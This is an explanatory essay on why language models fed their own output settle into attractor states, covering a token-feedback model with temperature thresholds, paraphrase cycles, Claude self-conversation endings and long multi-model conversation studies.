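When a/τ is below 1, the only equilibrium is an even balance, and every history returns to it. When a/τ is above 1, the even balance is unstable, and there is a stable equilibrium on either side of it. At a/τ = 2, one token makes up 98% of the text in each stable equilibrium. Which token dominates depends partly on the prompt and partly on chance in sampling the first tokens. Raising the model's temperature until a/τ falls below 1 removes both of these equilibria.

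The equation also gives the speed of forgetting. Near an even balance, x is proportional to t^(a/τ − 1). Suppose that a 1,000-token prompt is 55% token 1 and that a/τ is 0.5. The imbalance then shrinks as 1/√t, so it halves when the text is four times as long, at about 4,000 tokens, and falls to a tenth at about 100,000. With a/τ = 0.9, halving it takes about a million tokens. The model forgets its prompt in the limit, but the prompt would still have most of its effect within any ordinary conversation.

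Above the threshold, imbalances grow. At a/τ = 2, a small imbalance grows in proportion to the length of the text, so a prompt with 51% token 1 leads on average to a 2,000-token text with 52% token 1.

Having two locked-in states is compatible with the result that a finite window allows only one long-run distribution, because the model eventually switches from one state to the other and the distribution covers both. The switch may take an extremely long time. With a window of 100 tokens at a/τ = 2, the average wait is more than 10¹⁴ tokens, under the simplifying assumption that each new token replaces a random one in the window instead of the oldest.

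### A temperature threshold for every model

In transformers with several layers, token frequencies no longer summarise the history, because the same token produces different keys and values in different contexts. Blumer and colleagues therefore track the distribution of all stored keys and values, and derive an equation of the same form for it. Their proof allows any fixed number of layers, feed-forward parts, normalization, and a mixture of layers that attend to the whole history and layers that attend only to recent tokens. It also covers RoPE, a common way of encoding positions by rotating queries and keys. The effects of the rotation average out, although the rotation itself never settles.

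They then prove that each such transformer has a temperature above which this distribution converges to a single limit, whatever the prompt. Within the network, what a layer stores depends only on the layers before it, so feedback can sustain itself only if the history changes which tokens the model samples. Raising the temperature τ weakens this effect roughly in proportion to 1/τ, because it makes the token probabilities more even regardless of the history. Once the effect is weak enough, two different histories always move closer together.

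The statistics converge, but the text keeps varying. The limit may also be gibberish, since in the one-layer model it approaches equal frequencies for all tokens as τ grows. The theorem gives no estimate of the threshold for any real model, so we can't tell from it whether an ordinary setting such as τ = 1 is above it. Below the threshold, the statistics may still converge, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

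### Three tokens that never settle

With three tokens, even the one-layer model can fail to converge. In the paper's example, each token suppresses one of the others:

probability of token 1 ∝ exp(−c × frequency of token 2)

probability of token 2 ∝ exp(−c × frequency of token 3)

probability of token 3 ∝ exp(−c × frequency of token 1)

If token 1 is common, token 3 becomes rare, which makes token 2 more likely. As token 2 spreads, token 1 declines, and that makes token 3 more likely. Each token becomes common in turn, and the cycle never ends.

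The only equilibrium is a third of each, and it is unstable when c is greater than 6. Blumer and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the frequencies then never converge. At c = 7, their numerical solution spirals outward from the equilibrium onto a loop of fixed size and keeps going round it.

Each lap takes far more tokens than the one before. The rates at the equilibrium for c = 7 imply that the text grows about 22-fold over one lap, so a lap that starts at 1,000 tokens ends at about 22,000, and the next ends at about 500,000. Someone who watched only the stretch from 10,000 to 20,000 tokens would see a slow trend and have no reason to suspect a cycle.

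Raising the temperature τ above c/6, or about 1.17 for c = 7, makes the equilibrium stable and stops the cycling in this model. But for every temperature there is a transformer that never settles. Multiplying a model's output embeddings by 100, for example, cancels a hundredfold increase in τ, so the scaled model behaves at τ = 100 as the original does at τ = 1.

### Adding a user

Blumer and colleagues leave out the user, but it is easy to add one to the two-token model. Suppose that the history is mostly token 1 and that a fixed share u of all new tokens comes from a user who only ever writes token 2. The equation becomes

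dx/ds = (1 − u) × tanh(ax/τ) − u − x.

At a/τ = 2, the locked-in state survives some opposition and then disappears all at once:

| User's share of new tokens | Token 1 in the locked-in history |
|---|---|
| 0% | 98% |
| 5% | 92% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 15% | 75% |
| 16% | No such state |

Just above the threshold of about 16%, the only remaining equilibrium is a history that is 98% token 2. The model now repeats the user's token as persistently as it used to repeat its own. A stronger tendency to repeat raises the threshold, to about 29% at a/τ = 4.

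Even when a locked-in state disappears, the model can take a long time to leave it. Suppose the model has written 10,000 tokens at a/τ = 2 before the user arrives. If the user then supplies 20% of the new tokens, the two tokens don't become equally common until the text is about 28 million tokens long. If the user supplies half, this happens at about 46,000 tokens. This might be one reason to start a new chat when a conversation has gone wrong, although real users and models do far more than repeat two tokens.

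A user who changes behaviour also moves the equilibrium. At a/τ = 0.5, a user who supplies 20% of the new tokens pulls the history towards 67% token 1 when writing token 1, and towards 33% when writing token 2. If the user switches each time the text has doubled in length, the share of token 1 swings between about 47% and 53% forever. If the user switches every 1,000 tokens, each stretch becomes a shrinking fraction of the text, and the share settles near 50%. Changes on the scale of the whole conversation, such as a new project that takes up as much text as everything before it, prevent the share from converging.

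A real user also reacts to what the model writes, which creates a second loop. The convergence theorem does not cover users or ten-turn conversations, so the levelling-off that some researchers have measured in dialogue needs separate evidence.

### Paraphrasing a paraphrase

Experiments on self-generated text are much shorter than the theory's limit, but some show repeated patterns within a few steps. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the result, and so on for 15 rounds. They mostly alternated between two versions. In one example, GPT-4o-mini described the filibuster as a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9.

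To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. On English sentences, the average score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. Neighbouring rounds differed more than rounds two apart, which confirms that the text was alternating and had not just stopped changing.

The cycle occurs because a paraphrase has to differ from its input and keep the meaning, and the version before that input does both. When the researchers also showed the model that earlier version and required something different from both, the cycle grew to three steps. Other tasks whose output can lead back to their input had similar cycles, including translation back and forth, which scored 0.87.

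The cycle was also hard to break. It persisted when the researchers switched among four models or four prompts. Higher temperatures weakened it but eventually produced nonsense. On longer texts, replacing 5% of the words with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. But the procedure favours repetition, because in each round the researchers generated ten candidates and kept the most probable.

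Unlike the three-token cycle, these cycles have no growing history to slow them down, because each paraphrase depends only on the text just before it. Each cycle takes two rounds however long the run lasts. The set-up is closer to the Markov chain with a finite window, in which a loop can last longer than anyone could practically observe.

### Claude talking to itself

When two copies of a model talk to each other, both keep the whole conversation in the prompt, which is closer to what Blumer and colleagues describe. In its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), Anthropic reported on 200 such conversations of 30 turns each, with opening instructions like "You have complete freedom". Nearly all soon turned to consciousness, and the word "consciousness" appeared 96 times per conversation on average. Most then moved on to mutual gratitude and cosmic unity, and some ended in strings of emoji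 or blank messages. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called this pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

The end state depended on the models having to continue. When they could stop, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before any of the spiritual language. An outside speaker seems to make the state rarer but not impossible. In automated safety tests, where another model gave Claude specific tasks, about 13% of conversations reached it within 50 turns. Those tests differed from the free conversations in many other ways, so they don't isolate the effect of the outside speaker.

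Later Claude models end up elsewhere. In April 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos Preview compared several generations, again with 200 conversations of 30 turns for each model. Anthropic found these common endings:

| Model | Ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
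| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular talk about being unable to finish | 55% |

Spiritual bliss disappeared entirely starting with the 4.5 generation. The set-up was the same for every model, so the differences in how conversations ended must come from the models, and probably from their training. In every generation, conversations without an outside goal lost direction. Some began with a small task or question for the two copies to pursue together, but this structure faded within a few turns.

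Anthropic also tested a user who sent only the word "hi", again and again. Mythos Preview replied with confusion for about seven turns, then invented a story or game and built on it for 50 to 100 turns. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emoji or to "hi". Such a conversation would have looked very different at turn 30 than at turn 120, so the other endings may also be only stages if they were observed around turn 30.

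A long run of one emoji looks like the locked-in state of the two-token model, since each repetition makes the next more likely. The system cards don't report token frequencies over time, so the match is unconfirmed. A direct test would check whether these frequencies change with the logarithm of length.

### Endings in other models

Some loops form early. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a forum post from February 2026, conversations between copies of the open model OLMo fell into exact two-step loops of empty assistant phrases between turn 2 and turn 11. One theory in the post is that the unfamiliar situation pushes a model away from its training data and back to the repetitive behaviour it had before it was trained as an assistant. If so, the unfamiliar prompt may contribute as much to the loop as the feedback from the model's own output.

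Ko and Geiping provide some evidence that where a conversation ends up depends on the model rather than on the debate format. When they replaced the supporter and opponent roles with neutral ones, different models' conversations still moved apart. When they repeated some of the debates three times, the repeats also ended up in similar regions.

Their numerical measure of separation is less convincing. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's own replies, and they interpret any value above 1 as separation. But the squared distance already includes the spread of both models' replies, so the value exceeds 1 even if the two regions coincide. If the two spreads were also equal, the value would be 2, and half of the eight reported values are below 2.

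### A thousand rounds

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest runs. Three copies of the same model talked to each other for 1,000 rounds with no set topic. The researchers did this three times for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They converted each ten-round block of text into a vector that represents its meaning, then measured the distances between these vectors, where 0 means that two vectors point the same way.

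The models kept introducing new words, but the meaning stayed close to where it began. The last 500 rounds averaged a distance of only 0.19 from the first ten. Reddit discussions matched for length and topic ranged more widely than the models' conversations, by 0.14 on the same measure. The range of meanings within a stretch of text also narrowed slightly over time.

The levelling-off alone would be weak evidence of a pull towards a fixed state, because text that varied at random around one topic would also stay at a constant distance from its start. The comparison with people on Reddit is more informative, but those people could bring in outside news and experiences, while the models had only their own conversation.

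The effect of temperature fits the theory better. When Kong and colleagues raised τ from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of Phi-4, a small open model, grew about 36-fold, yet the average distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. Runs could apparently settle in different places at low temperature, as in the two-token model with two equilibria, but they all ended up alike at high temperature, as the convergence theorem suggests they would. This is probably because nearly random strings of tokens have much the same vector whatever the prompt was. The match with the theory is also only qualitative. The effect of temperature was uneven between the extremes, and each speaker saw recent messages and selected older ones rather than the whole history.

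A single model that read only its own output levelled off in a similar way, so the pattern doesn't require several speakers. Inserting outside material every 30 rounds didn't reliably widen the range of meanings. The two-token model would predict this if the insertions made up only a small share of the text. A person who takes every other turn supplies much more outside text and can respond when the conversation starts to repeat itself.
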